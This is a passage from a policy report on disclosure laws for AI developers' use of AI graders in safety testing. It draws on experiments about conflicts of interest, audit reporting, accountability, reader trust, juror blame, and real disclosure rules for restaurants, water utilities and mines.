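Disclosure now helped clients. In the second experiment, 35 per cent of clients guessed within 10 dots when their advisers had to disclose, compared with 14 per cent when they did not. Advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave up money, earning $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason, even though they were advising strangers anonymously online. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people dislike being seen as biased and will pay something to avoid it.

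Almost all of the improvement came from advisers who refused the conflict. In the third experiment, those who accepted it overstated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it. Disclosure did not make them more honest, but it did not seem to license them to exaggerate further either. This conclusion is tentative because only 14 advisers in that experiment accepted a conflict they had to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein think moral licensing works best on people who can tell themselves they had no choice.

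The third experiment also included a group who could decide whether to disclose. Of these 85 advisers, 65 turned down the conflict of interest, and all 65 told the client so. Eleven of the 20 who accepted it also disclosed it, but only two of them explained that the client would guess the conflict from their silence anyway. Grossman's account of voluntary disclosure depends on this reasoning. Clients in the experiment received a notice whenever an adviser declined to disclose, which made silence obvious, but a system card that omits the AI grader carries no such notice.

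### Whether a developer can avoid AI-produced evidence

Relying too early on an AI system differs from having a conflict of interest, but a duty to disclose either one raises the same question of whether those who must disclose the problem can get rid of it instead.

Developers can hardly avoid using some AI-produced evidence. A developer that had only people write, run, grade and interpret its tests would need much more staff and time than its rivals, and might end up testing less. If a law requires developers to disclose only whether AI systems took part in the testing, nearly every large developer will say yes. None would be embarrassed to give the same answer as everyone else, and they would be like the coin-jar advisers, who could not avoid having a conflict of interest.

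Developers can avoid relying on unchecked AI evidence more easily than they can avoid AI evidence altogether. The company that used model A may be unable to do without it, but it can have experts regrade a sample of the runs before it signs. A law could therefore require developers to disclose which safety conclusions rest on AI judgments that nobody has independently checked. A developer could then have the judgments checked so that it could truthfully report "none", much as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers refused the conflict of interest so that they had nothing to disclose.

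The comparison is imperfect because an adviser lost a dollar or two by refusing the conflict of interest, whereas regrading might delay a developer's release by a week while a competitor goes ahead.

The advisers' refusal was also genuine, because it changed what they were paid for. A developer, however, could have an employee click "approve" on each of A's gradings and report that a person had graded every run. Cain's dissertation similarly warns that people will go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a duty to disclose. A law would have to define what counts as an independent check.

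Finally, the dot-counting advisers knew the right answer, so they knew when they were misleading someone. A developer who is convinced that A grades well has no deception to correct, so it would check A's grading only if it expected objections.

### Auditors who sign off on uncertain figures

An auditor's work is closer to that of a safety team. A company estimates the value of something with no market price, such as custom-built machinery, and the auditor decides whether the estimate is reasonable or has to change. Nobody can look up the right answer, and the client wants the auditor to sign off.

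Griffin (2014), in *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, tested whether auditors accept a more doubtful figure when the client's accounts explain the uncertainty behind it. The detailed results here come from Griffin's 2010 dissertation, on which the article draws. The participants were 91 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, with an average of 8.2 years' experience. They read about a manufacturer that valued its equipment at $3.45 million, which appeared too high to specialists at the auditors' own firm. Griffin varied how wide the specialists' range of values was and how subjective the information behind the valuation was. Some auditors also saw a footnote in the accounts that gave the key assumptions and the range of possible values. All the auditors rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to make the client change its figure.

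When the estimate was most uncertain, the average rating was 6.88 without the footnote and 4.34 with it. The footnote made auditors much more willing to leave the figure unchanged, even though it did nothing to correct the figure.

The evidence is weaker than this difference suggests. It comes from an unplanned comparison of about 25 auditors. Griffin's planned test, which covered all the estimates with a wide range, found no significant effect. The auditors may also have had a good reason for their tolerance. The article attributes it to moral licensing, but the dissertation had predicted it because extra information can make up for a less accurate figure. A safety team might similarly accept a doubtful conclusion because the system card will say that an AI system did the grading. That would be reasonable only if readers could use the information before the release.

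In Griffin's experiment the client wrote the disclosure. Under an international standard that took effect for accounts ending in December 2016, auditors of listed companies must themselves publish the "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in the audit. *The effect of key audit matters and management disclosures on auditors' judgements* (Ma, Coram and Troshani, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Asbahr and Ruhnke in which auditors were less likely to recommend correcting an uncertain value when they were reporting it as a key audit matter. Asbahr and Ruhnke also attribute this to moral licensing.

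Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2019), in *Does Considering Key Audit Matters Affect Auditor Judgment Performance?*, gave 73 auditors at two German firms the accounts of a fictional electronics manufacturer. They planted four signs that the company had overvalued one division, such as implausibly fast revenue growth, so the sceptical answer was the better one. About half the auditors learned that they would have to consider reporting the valuation publicly as a key audit matter. The rest would have to consider raising it privately with the company's governing body, as auditors already had to do.

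Auditors in the public group found the valuation more reasonable, by about 1.1 points on an 11-point scale in the study's fuller statistical model. In the simpler main test, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance almost 9 per cent of the time, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to demand a correction. The public group also reported making less effort, as moral licensing would predict, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back participants who had failed a question about which reporting duty they had.

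This study compared public disclosure with a private report to people who oversee the company, so both groups had an audience. Public disclosure had slightly worse results. This weakly supports the suggestion that facts about AI graders would do more good if given to a developer's board than if published in a report.

Ma, Coram and Troshani ran their own experiment on 50 senior auditors in Australia, 70 per cent of them partners or directors. The auditors felt less accountable for the accounts when they could report key audit matters, and also when the client had written a fuller footnote. But this did not make them more lenient. When both disclosures applied, they demanded larger corrections, possibly because the two together drew attention to the problem.

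Ma and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might help explain why their result conflicts with Asbahr and Ruhnke's. Asbahr and Ruhnke gave auditors a key audit matter that was already settled. In the Australian experiment, auditors knew that the reporting duty applied but had not yet decided what to report. People may use a finished disclosure as an excuse but be more careful when they still have to write it. The two studies cannot establish this because they are small and differ in many other ways.

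It is also unclear whether disclosing key audit matters usually changes auditors' behaviour. *The impact of key audit matter (KAM) disclosure in audit reports* (2019), a literature review, reports that most studies find no significant change. Experiments with jurors have produced mixed results on whether these disclosures protect auditors from blame, but an auditor who believes they do may still be less careful.

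### Accountability before and after a decision

Psychologists have studied the question of timing more generally in research on "accountability", the expectation of having to explain and justify a judgment to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

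Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

An experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, helps to explain why these conditions matter. It tested three ways in which people deal with having to justify themselves:

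- People who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, tend to adopt the audience's view. This takes little effort.
- People who don't know what the audience thinks have no safe answer to copy. They have to imagine objections from several directions, which makes them look harder at evidence against their first impression.
- People who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right, because changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake.

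Thinking about objections early can improve the judgment itself. In one of Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify their decision in a legal case remembered the evidence better and did not give too much weight to whatever they heard first.

What people have to justify also matters. Ma and colleagues distinguish process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which means having to justify the decision itself. For auditors, outcome accountability usually follows a bad result. A developer that answers only for outcomes will usually look careful, because most releases end without a disaster however poor the checks were. A developer that has to justify its process must explain why 100 transcripts were enough, even if nothing has gone wrong.

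Suppose the company that used model A tells its test designers at the start that they will have to defend how they check A's gradings to outside experts whose opinions they don't know. The designers then have reason to ask what a critic would say about a sample of 100, while it is still easy to enlarge. If they find out only while drafting the report, after the conclusion is written and the release date announced, they are more likely to argue that 100 is a normal spot check. An employee who noticed the weakness then and asked for another 500 transcripts would be an exception.

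A developer's lawyers know about a disclosure law all year, but its engineers may learn of it too late if they first hear of it when someone asks them to fill in a section of the system card. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to write a plan before testing begins that states what AI systems will do and how people will check them. The state laws already require developers to publish a safety framework, so lawmakers could require the framework to include this plan.

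Defining a good check precisely in law involves a trade-off. A developer that knows the regulator wants to see 500 regraded runs will probably supply 500 and not consider whether that number is right. This is an improvement if 500 is the right number. If the right number varies between tests, requiring developers to justify their sample size would work better, though it would be harder to enforce.

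### From individuals to companies

Most of these experiments measured one person's response to an artificial task, often in less than an hour. A frontier developer has hundreds of people working on a release, and the person who writes the disclosure usually isn't the one who sets the release date. Guilt and moral licensing occur in individuals, so an engineer may feel uneasy about an unchecked grader while an executive who has never seen the gradings feels nothing. The findings on strategic exaggeration apply more readily to companies, because a company can plan how to word a claim without anyone feeling guilty or licensed.

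Experimenters also struggle to reproduce commercial pressure. Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis told some auditors that the manufacturer was their only large client and that its finance chief disliked corrections. If anything, these auditors became slightly more sceptical. In follow-up questions, they said they expected the finance chief to complain but didn't feel significantly more pressure to avoid a correction. The researchers could not be sure whether the pressure had been too weak to matter or so obvious that it made the auditors wary. No auditor stood to lose a real client, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a developer would do if another week of checking meant losing its biggest customer to a rival.

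In real workplaces, staff also answer to people whose views they know. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised what would be acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. With the law in place, a safety researcher still answers to managers who want to release the model, and may care more about their reaction than about that of an unknown official in Sacramento whose views are uncertain.

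American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem after they failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warned that accountability was not a cure-all for such failures and recommended testing any reform in controlled field trials. A developer could run such a trial by telling evaluation teams that they would have to defend their use of AI graders to outside experts. Some teams would learn this at the planning stage and others only at the drafting stage. The developer could then count how many gradings each group had people check and how many of A's mistakes those people found.

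## Experiments on people who read disclosures

A developer will worry about objections only if it expects readers to notice a weak check and react to it. Experiments on readers give some idea of when they do. The experiments described here studied investors, members of the public and mock jurors. None gave a regulator an AI safety report to read, so applying the results to that case requires extrapolation.

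### What readers notice in a longer report

American auditors report "critical audit matters", their version of key audit matters. The rule filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator, limits these to important matters that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". Deciding whether model B's answers gave an attacker real help would require this kind of judgment.

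In a 2018 experiment by Sirois, Bédard and Bera, 98 students played bank loan officers while equipment tracked their eyes. They paid more attention to the parts of the accounts related to a key audit matter when the audit report named it, but less attention to the rest of the accounts when the report named several. A system card with six caveats about AI grading might similarly draw readers away from the page that explains who chose the scenarios.

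Longer reports can also be harder to read without changing readers' judgments. Carver and Trinkle gave audit reports to 150 non-professional investors. Those whose reports included critical audit matters found the reports less readable but valued the company about the same.

Disclosures influenced professional readers in one experiment but not in another. Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis compared 89 professional investors with 69 non-professionals. Changes in the key audit matters altered the professionals' view of the company's economic situation. They did not alter the non-professionals' view, possibly because the non-professionals struggled to process the information. But Boolaky and Quick found that key audit matters did not affect whether 105 bank directors would approve credit.

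The source of the information also matters. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe told business school alumni about the uncertainty in a company's estimates. Those who read about it in the auditor's report were more likely to stop investing than those who read the same facts in the company's footnotes. The effect shrank when the auditor added a paragraph offering assurance about the estimates. A warning about AI graders might therefore influence readers more in an Illinois auditor's report than in a system card, and a reassuring sentence after it could undo much of the benefit.

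These experiments measured attention and opinions, which are weaker evidence than counts of good and bad decisions. A student who skipped part of the accounts may have missed nothing important. A more direct test would put the same flawed AI-graded evidence in a five-page report and a hundred-page report, then count how many safety specialists found the flaw in each.

### Trust in the author and belief in the message

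Readers who notice the statement that an AI system graded the tests may also react to it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied how people react when someone, such as a supervisor, subordinate or professor, admits to using AI for tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art. Trust in the person who disclosed fell significantly in every experiment. There were 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*.

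Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone has done a job in the proper way. Trust still fell when they worded the disclosure differently, when readers already knew about the AI use, and when disclosure was compulsory. A developer therefore cannot count on readers to keep trusting it just because the law required the disclosure.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured belief in the message instead. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert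 AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with human label | 1.04 points lower | 2.89 lower to 0.80 higher |
| AI label compared with no label | 0.11 points higher | 1.73 lower to 1.96 higher |

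The labels did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Inattention doesn't explain this, because 94.6 per cent of those given the AI label believed the label.

The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect, such as a loss of 2.89 points, which would be about 30 per cent of the average gain in support. The gap between the AI and human labels was larger among participants who believed their labels (1.82 points, just short of statistical significance) and among older people (3.13 points, statistically significant). Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled message a better comparison for a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry no label. For a safety report, the comparison with a human expert may be more relevant, because a regulator might assume that experts had graded the tests until the developer disclosed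 otherwise.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed results on whether people are less influenced by text when they know an AI system wrote it. In one experiment, people who learned that an AI system had written some advice thought the system less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. In another, people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI system, especially when the other label was a human expert.

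Readers can trust an author less without believing the message less. Their trust depends partly on a guess about how the author works, but they can weigh the reasons in a message without trusting whoever wrote it. The messages in the policy experiment used evidence and logical arguments, a style that Gallegos and colleagues suggest people find credible whoever the author is. Carver and Trinkle saw something similar among the investors in their study. When a company's earnings only just met analysts' forecasts, disclosing critical audit matters made its managers seem less credible but did not change what investors thought the company was worth.

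Suppose a regulator reads that model A graded all 6,000 runs and that model B gives attackers no meaningful help. If the regulator reacts like Schilke and Reimann's participants, it will trust the developer less and may ask more questions. If it also reacts like the participants in the policy experiment, it will still believe the developer's unchecked conclusion that B is harmless.

The second reaction is less certain than the first. Readers of a policy argument can judge its reasons for themselves, but the regulator has probably not read the transcripts that contain the reasons for 6,000 gradings. It should therefore give more weight to who did the grading, but the policy experiment does not show whether a real regulator would.

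A general loss of trust is also a poor guide to which developer has been careless. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller among people who liked the technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. If readers react only to the label, a developer that had experts regrade 500 runs would lose as much trust as one whose staff read 100 transcripts.

A warning about the evidence may affect readers' beliefs more than a label saying who produced it. In *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020) showed audit reports to business students, financial analysts and attorneys. Readers had less confidence in a part of the accounts when the auditor flagged it as a critical audit matter. An earlier version of the study, summarised by Posner (2016), found no loss of confidence in the report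 as a whole. A regulator needs a similar effect, because doubt about one AI-graded result is more useful than vague distrust of the company. "We have not measured how often the grader is wrong" might therefore work better than "AI-assisted", although an experiment on company accounts cannot show whether it would.

### Why a developer might choose vague wording

The trust penalty gives a developer some reason to use less AI judgment. Replacing an AI grader with competent experts would help if the grader was unreliable, but it would do harm if the grader was more accurate than the experts.

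An easier response is to keep the AI system and describe it less clearly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined how the amount of detail about AI use in news writing affects readers' trust. Its findings suggest that some forms of disclosure do not reduce trust, and that readers' wish for more transparency can conflict with their trust in AI-assisted news. If wording affects trust, a developer's communications staff have reason to look for the wording that loses the least trust, which may not give a regulator the most information.

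Schilke and Reimann report in an account for the University of Arizona that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use than when the user admits it. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting it does a developer 10 units of harm and exposure does 25. Staying silent would then do the developer less harm on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. Without a law, that chance may be low. An auditor with access to internal files would raise it, and a fine for omitting the information would increase the harm from exposure.

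### Jurors who read the disclosure after the harm

A juror reads the same statement already knowing that something went wrong. In the audit experiments, mock jurors decide how much to blame an auditor who approved accounts that later proved false. The researchers vary whether the auditor had flagged a difficult matter beforehand.

Some experiments found that people blamed auditors less when the auditors had flagged a risk in advance. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes*, tested 528 online participants and found that flagging reduced blame only for errors that would otherwise have been hard to foresee. Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability*, also found that flagging the area in dispute reduced blame. They trace such reductions to changes in two beliefs,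 that the fraud was easy to detect and that the auditor had quietly gone along with it. Their result is less certain than it looks, because an earlier version of the study found no significant effect of flagging.

Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016), in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision*, found the opposite. Their 234 student jurors blamed auditors more when the report flagged a matter, particularly if the company had followed a precise accounting rule. Under such a rule, even flagging an unrelated matter increased blame. In *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, a University of Alabama thesis, jurors also found against the auditor more often when the report contained a paragraph emphasising some matter, whether or not it was the one that later went wrong.

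Kachelmeier and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. In their first study, readers held the auditor less responsible for an error in an area the auditor had flagged. In a second, with students as mock jurors, the reduction came from matters of *measurement uncertainty*, such as the value of an asset with no market price, and not from *categorical* matters, where hindsight shows that a decision was simply right or wrong.

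| Experiment | Readers | Effect of flagging on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brasel and colleagues | 528 online participants | Lower, if the error was otherwise hard to foresee |
| Brown and colleagues | Mock jurors | Lower, if the flagged area was the one in dispute |
| Gimbar and colleagues | 234 students | Higher, most of all under a precise rule |
| Kachelmeier and colleagues, first study | Business students, analysts, attorneys | Lower for an error in the flagged area |
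| Kachelmeier and colleagues, second study | Students as mock jurors | Lower, driven by uncertain measurements |

A warning about an uncertain value alerts investors that even a careful auditor might be wrong. In the University of Texas at Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), Kachelmeier compared such a warning to a product label, in that it moves some of the risk of loss from the auditor to the reader.

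A precise rule protects an auditor who followed it, because jurors think the rule left the auditor little choice. Flagging the matter weakens that protection by showing that the auditor had a judgment to make. Under a vaguer rule, jurors already believe the auditor had a choice, so flagging removes less protection.

### What a jury might make of an AI grader

The state laws set no precise standard for checking an AI grader, so developers have no compliance defence that disclosing their checks could weaken. If a regulator required experts to regrade 500 runs, a developer that had exactly 500 regraded could tell a jury that it had followed the rule. But if it had also published doubts about whether 500 was enough, the plaintiff could use them to argue that it knew 500 was too few. A precise rule might therefore improve checking but discourage developers from disclosing the limits of their checks.

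The kind of judgment the AI system made also matters. "We put the grader's error rate between 1 and 4 per cent" is an uncertain measurement, and a jury might accept that a careful developer could get it wrong. Most individual gradings are more like "This answer gives no help to an attacker", which looks categorical once an attacker has used the answer to break into a water utility. For these gradings, the experiments give less reason to expect that disclosure would protect the developer.

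A frank statement might even count against the developer. In another mock-jury experiment, jurors found auditors negligent more often when the audit report named a difficult matter and described the procedures used to deal with it. Naming the matter alone made no significant difference, and explaining what level of assurance an audit provides reduced the effect of describing the procedures. "Staff read 100 of 6,000 transcripts" describes a procedure, and a plaintiff would ask why a company that knew the figure thought it sufficient. So a developer's lawyers could be most eager to remove, or surround with disclaimers, the specific facts that help a regulator before release.

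In the earlier example, a developer with legal cover waited only if the chance of an objection exceeded 0.3. If disclosure instead raised its possible loss from 600 to 800, the expected loss from relying on the AI would be 40, and the developer would wait if that chance exceeded 0.1. The same statement could therefore make premature reliance more or less attractive, depending on how the developer expects a jury to interpret it.

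A developer's disclosure may also put pressure on outside evaluators. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes research on companies that failed after their auditors had raised no doubt about their survival. People blamed the auditor more if the company's managers had disclosed such doubt, reasoning that the auditor should have seen the failure coming. They blamed the auditor less if the audit report had discussed the matter, because they took this as a sign that the auditor had dealt with it. By analogy, if a developer discloses that an AI system graded its tests, an outside evaluator who approves the results without mentioning this may risk being blamed for a later failure. That risk would give the evaluator its own reason to press for better checks before signing.

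Stopping a disclosure can also hurt whoever made it. *Juror Perceptions of Auditor Liability after a Critical Audit Matter is Removed* tested reports from which the auditor had dropped a matter flagged in earlier years. Jurors considered the auditor more negligent, especially when the matter had appeared for several years. A developer might therefore hesitate to volunteer details about its AI graders for one model, because leaving them out of the next report could look like concealment. A legal duty to disclose these details would remove that reason for withholding them.

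### Lawyers' reactions and the urge to disclose everything

Posner reports that in the 2016 version of Kachelmeier's study, defence attorneys held auditors less responsible if the auditors had flagged any area, even the wrong one. Plaintiffs' attorneys held auditors heavily responsible whatever they had disclosed, though when asked further they conceded that flagging the right area could strengthen the auditor's position. Analysts and business students blamed auditors who had flagged the right area less than those who had flagged the wrong one, but not significantly less than those who had flagged nothing.

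The researchers saw that this could lead auditors to flag too much, since a long list is more likely to include whatever later goes wrong. A developer with the same fear could list every stage at which an AI system handled the evidence and every way it might have failed. That would add to regulators' information overload before the release.

A rule that protects honest judgment might reduce this fear. Brown and colleagues tested one that stopped jurors from second-guessing an auditor's decision if the auditor had acted in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The rule resembles the exception in California's law on misleading statements. It lowered blame on average, but the few jurors who still found against the auditor awarded higher damages than they would have without it. A developer under such a rule would be less likely to be found liable but would owe more if it was, and whether that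 made it more careful would depend on how much it could afford to pay.

A case may also settle without reaching a jury. Fingland, Pickerd and Piercey, in *How Does High Uncertainty in Accounting Estimates Impact Auditor Litigation Risk?*, review an experiment in which jurors and specialist attorneys read the same case. High uncertainty in the company's estimates moved the jurors' verdicts and the attorneys' proposed settlements in opposite directions. A developer's lawyers might therefore word the same admission differently depending on whether they expected a trial or a settlement.

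## Natural experiments: disclosure rules that changed conduct and rules that did not

Researchers have also measured how restaurants, water utilities, mine owners and heart surgeons responded to real disclosure rules. These groups had more to lose than the participants in the experiments above, who risked a few dollars or gave a verdict in an invented case. Some rules appear to have made people safer, but the evidence for the best-known success is weaker than its supporters thought, and one kind of disclosure seems to have harmed the sickest patients.

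### Comparing those a rule covers with those it does not

A fall in violations after a disclosure law takes effect might have happened without the law. Researchers therefore take the change where the law applied and subtract the change among similar firms or places it did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) quotes an example from 1998, the year Los Angeles County introduced public hygiene grades for restaurants. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3 per cent in the county that year and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. The difference of 16.5 percentage points is a first estimate of the effect of grading.

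The estimate is right only if admissions in both places would have moved in the same way without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether admissions in the two places moved together in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, in which they analyze the data as if the law applied somewhere it did not. If the method finds an effect there too, something other than the law probably caused the change.

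### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already scored each restaurant out of 100 about twice a year. They now also left a card for the window, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made owners display the card at once, while others let them choose for several months.

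The economist Ginger Zhe Jin, who argues that disclosure can work even without many readers, studied the cards with Phillip Leslie. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, they estimate that requiring restaurants to display the cards raised inspection scores by 5.3 per cent. Compared with before the cards, revenue rose 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell about 1 per cent at those with a C. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue, so the cards gave owners a financial reason to care about scores they had been receiving for years.

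Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner. Every restaurant in the county got a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie had no permanently ungraded restaurants to compare them with. The county also changed its scoring criteria two months after introducing the cards, although Jin and Leslie tried to adjust for this. And inspectors may have become more lenient once a low mark could cost an owner money.

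Jin and Leslie therefore turned to hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illness with other digestive disorders, and estimated that grading had cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 per cent. Ho and colleagues report that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and that people cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the debates the team identified. Ho and colleagues also say that Fung, Graham and Weil, whose account of successful disclosure appears in the section on theory, relied only on the Los Angeles evidence when they presented restaurant grades as a model.

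Ho and colleagues initially trusted the result. They planned to use the same outcome in a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and King County, but found that hospital cases varied too much for them to detect even a 20 per cent effect reliably. They went back to the California data to see why Los Angeles had been different, extending the hospital records from five years to 26 and adding laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and was fading when grading began. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch.

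Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants. Its reported salmonella cases fell from 20.3 to 12.0 per 100,000 people in 1998, while those in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. The calculation that seemed to show a benefit from grading makes Los Angeles look worse when Orange County is the comparison. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grading, and the estimated effect there was about as large as in Los Angeles.

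The model wrongly assumed that food-related illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where food-related illness was falling and other digestive disorders were becoming more common. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect shrank from a fall of about 24 per cent to roughly zero.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they report that the fall is pronounced only in comparison with central and northern California, and is not significant in comparison with the rest of southern California. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, extends their new analysis back two years and finds no evidence that grading affected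 admissions.

The outbreak is the better explanation because it also accounts for the improvement in counties without cards. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did respond to the grades, but there is no good evidence that fewer of them fell ill. Similarly, if developers published better figures after a law on AI graders, it could be unclear whether their checks had improved. Finding out would require a measure that neither the developers nor their usual evaluators controlled.

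Hygiene scores can also influence people choosing a restaurant online. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration between researchers, San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. An alert on the pages of restaurants with serious violations reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and a restaurant that had received an alert was less likely to get another.

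### Water utilities that had to report to their customers

Water utilities offer a test of disclosure without much competition, because their customers can hardly switch supplier. In 1996 Congress required every community water system to report annually to its customers on the contaminants it had detected and any standards it had violated. The first reports covered 1998. Systems serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could instead publish it locally or supply it on request.

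Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, compared large and small water suppliers in Massachusetts. Before 1998 the large ones had broken the rules about once every two years. Having to mail the report caused the 30 to 44 per cent fall in violations that Jin cites in defence of disclosure, and it cut the large suppliers' more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. The full study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, covered 517 water systems between 1990 and 2003. Its main weakness is that large and small suppliers differ in more than how they send out reports. A large supplier may have engineers and money that a small one lacks, and might have improved faster even without the mailing requirement.

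Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to more than 46,000 water systems across the country. They matched systems with similar characteristics and past violations but different disclosure requirements. They estimate that disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33 per cent and that the improvement lasted at least four years. Having to report at all had more effect than having to mail the report or put it online.

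The national figure also has weaknesses. Every community water system had to prepare a report, so there was no fully exempt group for comparison, and Congress changed other parts of the drinking-water law at the same time. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health-related violations to the federal database. Utilities can also choose their samples to avoid detecting a violation, and earlier researchers had caught some doing so. Baker and colleagues could not test for this because they would have needed paper records from every system. They did test whether utilities were adding extra disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Doing so could reduce the violations customers fear most while creating others, but they found no sign of it.

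Bennear and Olmstead have changed their explanation of why the reports worked. In the Massachusetts study they favoured political pressure, meaning that utilities clean up because they expect complaints from the public. They thought it unlikely that utilities had learned anything from compiling the reports, since utilities already had to monitor violations and report them to the state. In the national study, utilities responded in much the same way whatever the income, race or politics of their customers. Bennear, Olmstead and Baker now think the most likely cause is learning and better procedures inside the utility, though they had no data on those procedures.

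Their original objection still partly holds, because somebody at the utility already knew the figures. Perhaps the annual report brought them to managers who had the authority to fix the problem. Neither study tested this, but if it is right, it supports Eric Orts's argument that a firm may review its own performance while preparing a disclosure. A utility can use this year's violations to run the same waterworks better next year. But a developer releases model B only once, so what it learned from writing the report would mostly improve the tests of its next model.

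### Mine owners who had to sign for their safety record

A mining disclosure rule is a closer parallel to making a developer's leaders sign for an AI-assisted safety judgment. After 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress added a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. Mine owners that file reports with the SEC must include serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards.

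Since 2000, the federal mine safety agency had already been publishing each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website, typically within a day of an inspection. The new law put information from that website into documents that investors read and top managers certify.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with 23,533 whose owners did not, using records from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent in the first group relative to the second. Workers at the affected coal mines also produced less per hour, which added labour costs of about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

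The main weakness of this comparison is that the disaster itself may have alarmed large listed companies more than small private ones, so the listed companies might have improved without any new disclosures. Christensen and colleagues looked for such a difference after two accidents in January 2006, which killed 14 miners and led to a safety law covering every mine. Both groups of mines reacted to that law in the same way, and their safety records had followed similar trends before 2010. These checks make the disaster a less likely explanation, although 29 deaths at a single mine may have frightened companies in a way that the earlier accidents did not.

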